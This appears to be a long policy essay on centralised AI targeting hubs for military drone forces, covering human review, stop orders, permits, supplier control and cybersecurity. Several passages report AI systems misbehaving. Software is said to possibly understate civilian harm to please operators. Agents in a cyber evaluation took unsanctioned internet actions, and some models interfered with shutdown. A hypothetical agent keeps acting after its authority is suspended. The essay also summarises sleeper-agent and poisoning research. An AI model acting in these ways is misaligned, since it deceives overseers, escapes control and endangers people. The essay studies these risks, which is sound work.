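In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that just putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. She thinks armed forces are well placed to do better, since they can test and train their users more thoroughly than most employers can. She also points out that human intervention can make things worse. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

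The catapult computer does one narrow job that engineers have tested exhaustively, whereas target recognition systems can make frequent errors. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as poor weather. Those figures are old, and Maven may have improved a great deal. But supervisors need to know how accurate it is in the conditions they are working in to decide how much to defer to it.

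An officer's knowledge of where a model makes mistakes goes out of date when the software changes. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release, and that in May the department raised the number of suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. An officer who has spent six months learning one model's mistakes may have to start again with its successor.

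People at a hub can also review only what the hub shows them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe an officer choosing among software-generated strike options, each with an estimate of civilian harm. They warn that the software might learn to produce the answers its operators want, for example by understating civilian harm, or to favour targets that are easy to confirm over more important ones. An officer who checked every proposal would not notice the second problem, because each proposal would be correct.

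Lavender is the best-known case of rapid approval. In a 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli magazine +972, one of the six anonymous intelligence officers interviewed said he spent 20 seconds on each target at one stage of the war. According to the officers, Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

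If the officers' numbers are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,170 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty-six people working eight-hour shifts daily could finish the longer check in a month, so a shortage of time does not explain why the officers spent only 20 seconds on each name. They said that commanders had approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine why the machine had picked each person. A hub would make it equally easy to spread an instruction like that through a whole force and to correct it.

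### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The evidence so far concerns people who relied too much on a shared system, but a poorly connected crew can also make a fatal mistake. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, one such crew, operating an American Patriot battery, shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide.

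Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The board listed several contributory factors, including overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, crew training that gave too little attention to false alarms, and the probable failure of the Tornado's identification signal. It also listed the battery's isolation, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with the wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly.

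This is evidence for the hub, or at least for the shared picture it provides. But ten days later a Patriot battery shot down a second friendly aircraft, a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the battery was responding to a false missile track and an order from its headquarters to bring its launchers to "ready". Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The headquarters had the authority to hold the battery back, but its order set off the launch, apparently unintentionally.

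A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, found in 2005 that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software, an approach designed for heavy missile attacks. In the Iraq war, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If each sortie had a one in 20,000 chance of being mistaken for a missile and shot down, we would expect about two such losses. The panel also found that the air-defence systems were far from sharing one reliable picture. Better links between batteries might have lowered the chance of a mistake, but a crew that believed its display would still have fired when the display was wrong.

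### Checking a sample instead of every strike

Some advocates of central supervision would have people watch for patterns and leave individual strikes to rules. The simplest way to do this is to review a random sample of attacks. Suppose again that 100 of 5,000 attacks in a day are wrong. A team that spends ten minutes on each of 250 randomly chosen attacks needs 42 person-hours. It would find five mistakes on average, and has a better than 99% chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁰) of finding at least one. That would be enough for a commander to see that something is wrong with the software and pause it. No operator with a handful of independent drones could do this as quickly.

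Drawing that conclusion would not prevent the other 95 mistakes if the attacks had already taken place. Sampling is also very unlikely to catch a rare error. If one target in 5,000 is a school, the team has a 5% chance of picking it for review.

It makes sense to spend more time on the proposals that are most likely to harm civilians. If 500 of the 5,000 lie near homes, schools or hospitals and get ten minutes each, and the rest get one minute, the work takes 158 person-hours instead of 833. That is 20 people on eight-hour shifts. But somebody has to sort the proposals first. At Minab the database described the school as a base, so software that sorted by the database would have given it one minute unless it also had data on what stood nearby.

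Both methods need a complete record of what the hub proposed. According to the Army's 2025 memo, an early NGC2 prototype lacked such a record. Both also need evidence from outside the hub, just as the officers in 1980 had to telephone NORAD instead of looking at another screen.

Even a perfect check of every target would miss some mistakes. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that commanders mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. People who review targets one at a time are not asked to judge whether another 300 strikes would achieve anything. The people who set the hub's objectives make that decision, and the hub can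 show them only what it has hit.

### What Directive 3000.09 leaves out

American policy gives little guidance on how much review is enough. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) governs weapons that select their own targets and weapons with partial autonomy, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Three senior officials generally must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before units receive it. The exceptions are mainly supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles rather than at people.

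The directive also sets design requirements that would suit a hub. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the technology and data sources must be open to audit. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask an operator for further instructions.

But the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover decision-support software. They think this software has escaped scrutiny because officials assume that human judgement stays intact when software only gives advice.

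Oddly, under that exclusion, the hypothetical force of 1,000 drones could face less scrutiny if a hub chose its targets than if the drones chose their own. If the drones choose their own targets, the Pentagon has to put them through senior review twice. If a hub chooses the targets and an officer sends each one to a drone, the drones count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review, and the hub arguably falls outside the directive altogether. The drones would still have to pass testing and allow appropriate human judgement, but the software that picked the targets would face neither requirement, even if the officer sent on everything it proposed.

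If the Pentagon removed the officer, the hub and drones together would seem to meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, since they could select and engage targets without further human intervention. A lawyer could still argue about where the weapon ends and the command system begins. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to settle this by treating the software kill chain itself as a weapon system. That approach would need a limit, because a digital map also influences what a commander attacks, and few people would want three senior officials to approve every map.

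Rosen and Anderson-Samways would amend the directive so that a named person is accountable for each engagement involving AI that generates targets or recommends lethal force, and so that lawyers review such AI as a means or method of warfare. They also want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting process. At 5,000 targets a day and four stages, spending one minute per stage, which may be too little for careful review, would take 333 person-hours a day, or 42 people on eight-hour shifts.

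Congress could also set a minimum time for human decisions. ARI suggests at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. Five seconds might let somebody stop an obvious mistake, such as a missile heading for an aircraft already identified on the screen as friendly. But if the same minimum applied to the hub's proposals, one officer could legally approve 5,000 targets in a seven-hour shift.

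A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September, and to review it every year after that. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if a hurried revision reduced testing or the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. In late July, Just Security, which publishes legal analysis, described the update as still pending and recommended tighter definitions rather than a complete rewrite.

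A revision could bring hubs under the directive for the first time. But the memorandum that ordered the revision also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as Kane and Chaudhry note, so the Pentagon might extend the rules to hubs while loosening them for every system they cover.

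## Does one stop order work, and who else can give it?

The case for a hub assumes that supervisors who notice its software has gone wrong can stop the whole force with one order. For that to work, somebody has to issue the order in time, every platform has to receive and obey it, and the force has to be safe afterwards. A hub helps most with issuing the order and getting platforms to obey it. It can do little about platforms that have lost contact, and halting a whole force at once may itself be dangerous.

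### Issuing the order and getting machines to obey it

One commander can order 1,000 drones to stop through a hub without consulting anybody, but if ten controllers each run a group, someone has to contact all ten, and some will ask for a reason.

Even one commander may be too slow. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes timing the whole response, from detecting the problem to confirming that the order worked. Suppose the hub launches 30 attacks a minute, and its staff need four minutes to notice a fault, three to decide and one to send the order. By then the hub has launched 240 attacks. The article concludes that where events move too fast for people to respond, people have to set limits in advance and enforce them with mechanisms that the AI cannot rewrite.

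A hub can halt its drones by withholding permission to attack. But the hub may consist of many programs, and stopping one may not stop the rest. The article describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator finds unreliable data and suspends the software's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a software agent that had been doing part of the work keeps issuing changes through a separate service. Similarly, a planner for 1,000 drones might have passed a queue of attacks to another program before the commander stopped the planner.

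People stopped the software in a recent real case. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. Staff noticed unusual data transfers, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. They found no resulting real-world harm. An hour would be slow for a battle manager, because American forces hit about 42 targets an hour on the first day of the Iran campaign. In other experiments, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

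Stopping a force at the gate is therefore safer than stopping it at the planner. If no weapon can release without the gate's signature, the commander can tell the gate to stop signing, and it doesn't matter what the planner and its helpers propose after that. Eurasia Review also recommends that proof of a stop come from records the AI cannot alter. In the drone force, each drone's signature-checking chip could report that it had locked the weapon, and the hub's staff could assume that any drone that hadn't reported was still armed.

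### Lost-link behaviour

A drone that has lost contact can't receive the stop order or report anything. Its lost-link behaviour determines what it does next, and an enemy with a jammer gains something different from each of the common choices.

| Lost-link behaviour | If the commander orders a stop | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The drone is already leaving, if it holds fire on the way | The enemy can send the force home |
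| Loiter and wait | The drone circles until the link returns or fuel runs low | The enemy delays the attack and can shoot at circling drones |
| Continue the task | The drone carries on attacking | Little, unless the drone needs new tasks |

When the link fails, independent platforms usually continue. A force that depends on a hub can choose any of the three responses, so having a hub does not determine what happens.

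The programmed response to a lost link can also fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test flight from southern Maryland. A software fault kept it from returning as programmed, and it flew about 23 miles, into restricted airspace near Washington, before operators regained control.

In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) score how well people can override a cyber weapon. A system gets 1 if a designated operator can always abort, 0.5 if the abort depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 0 if there is no way to abort. They call their scores illustrative. A drone hub that sends its stop order over a radio link would score about 0.5, however good the commander's controls are. The scale does not account for permission that expires automatically, which needs no channel.

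### Permission that runs out

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 drones are out of contact when the commander orders a stop, and they are programmed to keep attacking when they lose contact. If every drone needs a permit that lasts 15 minutes, those 200 must stop attacking within 15 minutes of the order. Drones that lost contact earlier will stop sooner.

Drones that are out of contact when a stop order is sent can keep attacking until their permits expire. If N drones are out of contact, each makes R attacks an hour, and their permits have up to L minutes left, they can make at most N × R × L/60 more attacks. For 200 drones that each make one attack an hour and have up to 15 minutes left, the limit is 50 attacks.

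A shorter permit would reduce that number but leave the force disarmed more often. Suppose accidental outages last ten minutes on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and long ones rare. The share that outlast a newly renewed permit of L minutes is e^(−L/10). The figures below are invented, and the last row assumes drones can fly for four hours after the stop order.

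| Length of permit | Most attacks after the stop order | Accidental outages that disarm the drones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 17 | 61% |
| 15 minutes | 50 | 22% |
| 60 minutes | 200 | 0.2% |
| No expiry | 800 | None |

However, an enemy that learns firing permits last 15 minutes can deliberately jam the drones' communications for longer than that and attack while the drones are unable to fire. Expiring permits therefore give the enemy a way to stop the drones from firing, and a reliable one if the jamming covers the whole force.

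Group controllers could soften this by renewing permits over short-range links that are harder to jam. But a group controller might be faulty or disloyal, so its power to renew should also expire. If each controller could renew a permit four times without hearing from headquarters, a cut-off group could fight for at most 75 minutes. Commanders could also give longer permits for shooting down incoming missiles than for attacking ground targets.

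If a drone takes the time from satellite navigation signals, false signals could keep it operating after its permit expires, so it should keep time on board. Even a cheap quartz clock drifts by only a few seconds a day. Neither an expiry nor a stop order can bring back a missile that has already left, unless its makers built in a way to redirect it.

### Stopping in the middle of a battle

The European Union's AI Act, which Nayak and colleagues quote, requires that people be able to bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not cover military systems, but they also need a safe way to halt. Stopping an office computer is usually safe, but stopping a drone that is carrying a bomb over a town is not, and neither is switching off a brigade's defences.

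According to Eurasia Review, 47 states had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by November 2023. The declaration commits them to safeguards such as disengaging or deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways. It sets no time limit for doing so, and a commander may have good reasons to hesitate during a battle.

Suppose a commander suspects that an enemy has corrupted the hub. If the hub is corrupted and keeps running, 500 people will die. If the commander stops the force, 50 friendly soldiers will die without its protection, whether or not the suspicion was right. To minimize expected deaths, the commander should stop the force if the chance of corruption is above 10%. At 5%, the expected death toll is 25 if the force continues and 50 if it stops.

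If the commander can halt only the drones that attack ground targets while others keep shooting down incoming drones, and this reduces the deaths caused by stopping to ten, a stop becomes worthwhile at any chance above 2%, so the commander could act on much weaker evidence. But the defensive drones would still rely on a suspect hub for their picture of the sky, and Patriot batteries killed friendly airmen in 2003 while in a defensive role. The defensive drones would need their own sensors or stricter rules about what they may shoot at.

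Repeated false alarms make commanders more hesitant to order a stop. A commander who has stopped the force three times because of false alarms, and lost soldiers each time, will want better evidence before stopping it a fourth time. Rehearsing partial stops would help, as would treating a mistaken stop as an acceptable error, the way aircraft carriers treat a needlessly aborted landing.

### The Stryker wipe

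Anyone who can send a valid stop order can disarm the force, whether or not they have the authority to command it. In a civilian example from March 2026, attackers struck Stryker, an American medical technology company. A source with knowledge of the attack told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers appeared to have used Microsoft Intune, which IT staff use to manage a company's devices, to send a "remote wipe" command to every device connected to it.

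Paganini (2026) reports in *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* that tens of thousands of employee devices lost their data. An unnamed employee said people with company email on their personal phones had also lost data. Handala, which Paganini describes as a pro-Palestinian hacktivist group, claimed responsibility. Stryker's medical devices were unaffected. Its electronic ordering system was still offline days later, so customers had to order through sales representatives.

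If that account is right, the command worked almost exactly as a stop order should. It went out from one place, and a very large number of machines received and obeyed it. The check on who was giving it failed. Software that looks for malicious code has little to detect when the harmful instruction comes from the company's own tool.

A stop order has to work immediately in a real emergency, so the speed limits that can slow an intruder who orders attacks don't suit it. Designers can instead make a false stop less harmful. If the order locks the weapons until two officers lift the lock, a false stop delays the force for some time, but the force could lose its drones if the order erases software or makes them land wherever they are.

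They also have to decide how many people may give the order. Suppose ten officers can each stop all 1,000 drones, and each has an independent 1% chance a year of being corrupt or having their credentials stolen. The chance that at least one could wrongly disarm the whole force is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10% a year. If any two must agree, the chance falls to about 0.4%, but a genuine stop takes longer. A reasonable compromise would let each officer stop one group of 100 drones alone and require two officers to stop everything.

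Drones with no remote stop are immune to this kind of attack. An army that fears its enemy much more than its own machines might reasonably prefer them.

### Starlink over Ukraine

A supplier may also be able to shut a system down. Ukrainian forces depend heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, for communications and drone video. A hub that relied on Starlink would lose contact with its drones whenever the service stopped, even though Starlink is not itself a hub and assigns no targets.

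In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a cut in Starlink coverage in late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops were retaking territory in the south. According to the report, drones watching Russian forces lost their connection and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate. If Reuters was right, the head of a foreign company halted part of the army's operation without any Ukrainian commander's consent.

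A service can also stop without an order. On 24 July 2025 a failure in SpaceX's internal network software took Starlink offline worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front and that units had flown combat missions without a video feed. If those drones had needed 15-minute permits sent over Starlink, they would have been disarmed for more than two hours.

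In early 2026 the same dependence hurt Russia, whose units had been using Starlink terminals, some of them mounted on drones. Ukraine and SpaceX introduced checks that allowed only registered terminals to work in Ukraine. Russian users and some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time reportedly lost their connections.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

SpaceX can cut coverage because it runs the network. An AI company that hands over a copy of a model has a different kind of power, and how much of that power remains after delivery was central to a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Claude, the model in dispute, was already in use as part of a battle manager. Kane and Chaudhry recount that Central Command used it through Maven in the Iran campaign.

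Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. In March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or change its behaviour during a military operation.

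Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the Pentagon used a model after deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model doesn't change and that Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Updating Claude means replacing it with a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The limits on use are contract terms that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

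The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's use of Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. In later briefs the government said its true concern was that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. In August the judge ruled the designation unlawful. She found no basis for expecting sabotage and noted that many other defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates.

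Michael also objected to asking a supplier for permission, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond those limits. Still, a commander whose hub proposes 1,000 targets a day couldn't wait for a supplier's answer, so the Pentagon had reason to settle such exceptions beforehand.

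In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had by then abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It wrote that the matter depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November the administration urged it to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

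Neither ruling supports the fear that Anthropic could switch off a deployed Claude in mid-battle. The appeals court's concern about training is harder to dismiss. A supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks has in effect issued a stop order months in advance. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. A delay like that in a battle manager could leave soldiers without support. Testing before deployment would find many such refusals, but perhaps not all.

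That concern applies to every supplier. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the ruling could cover any firm that can cut off access for non-payment or send out an update. The suppliers of most of the commercial software around a hub would fit that description. The dissenting judge objected that the government could use the label against any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

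The limits at issue may apply directly to hubs. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying on CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications". He may have had older terms in mind, because Anthropic had agreed to remove most of its limits and the district court's record describes only the two it refused to drop. A hub would probably count as lethal autonomous warfare if it chose and attacked targets without anyone approving them, but probably not if officers approved each attack.

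### Depending on the hub

The Pentagon couldn't stop using Claude immediately either. It called Anthropic an unacceptable threat but gave its own offices 180 days to remove the company's products. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support the war in Iran even after talks with the company collapsed. By November, Michael said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

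Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a supplier gains influence just from being able to withdraw. They propose making models replaceable. The state would own the software that routes tasks, applies the rules, keeps the log and authorizes action, and commercial models would only supply analysis. If one supplier withdrew, the state could substitute another model or fall back on a simpler mode. Wei and Shu point out that a system that shuts down whenever its model is unavailable may be safe but is strategically brittle. They acknowledge that their argument is conceptual, and they test no working system.

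If a commander had to switch off the whole hub, replacing a model would not help, because the staff would have to do the work themselves. In exercises, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had once taken 2,000. Without the software, those 20 could presumably do about 1% of it, or ten targets a day if the hub had been proposing 1,000. A commander who expects that will be slow to switch it off, even with strong evidence that the hub is corrupted.

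Eurasia Review recommends that operators practise running essential functions without the AI, so that they can keep working if they withdraw its authority. For a hub, that might mean switching it off without warning for a day during a large exercise and making the staff plan by hand. This would be expensive, because the army would have to keep and train more planners than it needs on an ordinary day.

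## How likely is a hub to be compromised, and are separate platforms really separate?

The more often attackers can compromise a hub, the more commanders risk by being slow to switch it off. Nobody has published figures for how often a hub would be compromised, and no army is known to have run a complete one in a war. The closest evidence is the security history of NGC2, which puts the data and software of many commands on one platform, as a hub would, though it isn't a hub itself.

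### The memo of 5 September 2025

Gabriele Chiulli, an Army chief technology officer responsible for authorizing the NGC2 prototype, warned in an internal memo that the Army could not control who saw what on the platform, see what users did there or verify that the software was secure. Stone (2025) reported in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* that any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, and that the platform kept no log of what they did. It also ran outside companies' applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One of these had 25 high-severity flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still awaiting assessment.

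Chiulli thought an enemy was so likely to gain "persistent undetectable access" that the Army should treat the platform as a very high risk. In the memo, Chiulli also complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

The prototype would have failed Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor. It let people open secret files without checking their clearance, and it ran code the Army had not examined. It also lacked a log, which is the most awkward finding for supporters of a hub because they count on investigators being able to audit its decisions.

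Anduril, which led the work, replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already resolved the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true, but it does not address the findings about access, logging or other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*. He told Stone that the Army had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought problems remained in only one application.

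Some of this would apply to any hub. Somebody has to build a shared platform's audit log and sensible access rules, and Anduril had its prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract. A mistake in shared access rules also exposes everybody's data at once. But the Army could repair the platform in one place, and repairs would have taken longer if every brigade had a different system.

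The number of flaws is weaker evidence about hubs, because early prototypes often have many. WIN-T, the older network that NGC2 is replacing, also had major cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and 11 of the Army's 32 combat brigades already had the network when these were reported (Carrier Management, 2016). The memo did not show that anyone had broken into NGC2, or that an intruder could have used it to order an attack.

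### Security testing in 2026

The Army's main answer to the first finding is to control access by the attributes of the user and the data. A file might carry a label for its secrecy and subject, and the system would open it only for someone with the right clearance and job. This works only if the data is labeled correctly. According to GovCIO's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the Army's senior communications officer, said in October 2025 that the Army was still trying to achieve this kind of control.

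By July 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Joseph Welch, the official overseeing the modernization, told reporters that each application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, an officer of the 4th Infantry Division describes a test in which monitoring tools detected odd behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators worked out whether someone had compromised it. This is a real improvement on a platform whose owners could not see activity on it.

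All of these statements come from people responsible for NGC2. The most detailed outside review is *Army Modernization* (2026) by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It reports that the Army's test command evaluated an exercise in January and February but left the review of system vulnerabilities to later events. GAO's two recommendations concern schedule and cost. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the Army to know whether it has closed every gap that Chiulli found. The companies may not be much of a check either, because the Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* finds that industry leaders are taking a larger role in testing and overseeing the technology they sell.

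The Army is fielding NGC2 without waiting for an outside evaluation. III Armored Corps in Texas is already receiving the radios, satellite links and computers, according to Lawrence (2026), *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*. The tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

### One hub against ten controllers

The probability of compromise can't be estimated from NGC2's record, but a model with invented numbers can show which probabilities matter. The force is again 1,000 drones in ten groups, with six groups as the decisive share. If one well-defended hub commands them all, an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising it in a given year. If each group has its own controller instead, that chance is 5% for each controller, because the army has less money and fewer experts to protect each one.

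The hub does better on average. The army expects to lose 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 groups a year with a hub and 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 groups with separate controllers. But if the attacker's successes are independent of one another, the chance of losing six or more of the ten controllers is

P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10−k), for k from 6 to 10

which is about 3 in a million, against 1% for the hub.

That very small number holds only if the controllers' risks are independent. If a tenth of each controller's 5% annual risk comes from one cause that would expose all ten together, such as a flaw in shared software, the attacker has a 0.5% chance each year of getting the whole force.

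| Arrangement | Groups lost in a year, on average | Chance of losing six or more |
|---|---|---|
| One hub | 0.1 | 1% |
| Ten controllers, nothing shared | 0.5 | 0.0003% |
| Ten controllers, a tenth of the risk shared | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Ten controllers, half of the risk shared | 0.5 | 2.5% |

Sharing a tenth of the risk makes a decisive loss nearly 2,000 times more likely, although each controller is exactly as safe as before.

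If harm is proportional to the number of drones lost, the hub is better whenever it is harder to compromise than a single controller. If only a decisive loss matters, the hub is better when its risk of compromise is smaller than the shared part of a controller's risk. With these figures, that happens once the shared part exceeds a fifth of the controller's risk.

Most people would care about both kinds of harm. Suppose that losing one group does 1 unit of harm and that a decisive loss adds D units. The expected harm is then 0.1 + 0.01D for the hub and 0.5 + 0.005D for ten controllers that share a tenth of their risk. The two are equal when D is 80, so someone who thinks a coup or a lost war would be more than 80 times as bad as losing control of 100 drones should prefer the ten controllers.

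The controllers also face the same enemy. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that a state with an excellent hacking service attacks, with a 50% chance of breaking into each controller, and that there is no danger in other years. Each controller still has a 5% risk, but the chance of losing six or more is now 10% × 38%, or 3.8%, which is nearly four times the hub's. Running different software on each controller would not remove this shared risk, because it comes from the attacker's skill. The army would have to make each controller harder to break into.

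Dividing the force more finely does not help with shared flaws either. A thousand independent drones running the same code would have the same 0.5% chance of all falling to one flaw as the ten controllers. Using different suppliers helps much more. If two suppliers each equipped five controllers and a shared flaw affected only one supplier's products, an attacker who exploited it would compromise five groups and still need a sixth. The chance of a decisive loss would fall from 0.5% to about 0.2%, or to about 0.02% with three suppliers.

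The Army moved towards a shared platform when it chose Anduril's data layer for both test divisions. Lockheed Martin, which had been testing a rival version, will now help install Anduril's, according to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). The Army had a good reason, since the programme is meant to help units share data and a common layer makes that easier. But a flaw that let an attacker into the data layer would now expose both divisions.

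### How much separate systems share

Separately written programs do not fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different people made mistakes in the same difficult places.

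An update can also make thousands of organisations fail together. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. The affected organisations had little in common except this software. Ten drone controllers with ten different planners would be exposed to the same kind of failure if they all ran the same security software.

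CrowdStrike's mistake disabled computers but gave nobody control of them. Hackers did gain control through a supplier's update in 2020, after tampering with network software made by SolarWinds. The United States linked them to Russian intelligence. About 18,000 customers installed the altered version, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, unnoticed for months. They used well under 1% of the openings they had created, probably because they picked the most valuable and had limited time. Someone with a way into 1,000 drones might also be limited by time if each drone needed separate work, but could avoid that limit if one command worked on all of them.

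CrowdStrike promised afterwards to release updates in stages. An army could do the same by updating ten drones, flying them for a day and then updating the rest. That would catch a fault that appears immediately, but it would also delay repairs, which matters when an enemy already knows about the flaw. Garciga said in 2025 that the Army might soon let the Palantir cloud service beneath NGC2 deploy updates faster. Faster updates leave an enemy less time to exploit a known flaw, but they also leave less time for anyone to notice a bad update.

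Staging would not catch a sleeper agent whose hidden trigger had not yet occurred. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a military model that starts targeting allied forces. In an Anthropic experiment published in 2024, researchers trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in every model they tested, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and nobody has shown publicly that such an attack would work on a military system.

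If all ten controllers used the same poisoned model, a trigger that each could see, such as a date, would set off the hidden behaviour in all of them at once, so a hub built on that model would be no more dangerous in this case. Buying the model from a trustworthy supplier is only a partial defence, because inspectors cannot confirm what it will do by looking inside it. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this with arms control, where inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by its neutron signature.

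Even models from different companies make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong answers, models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Some wrong answers are tempting to everybody, which may explain part of the agreement. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An army that buys the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

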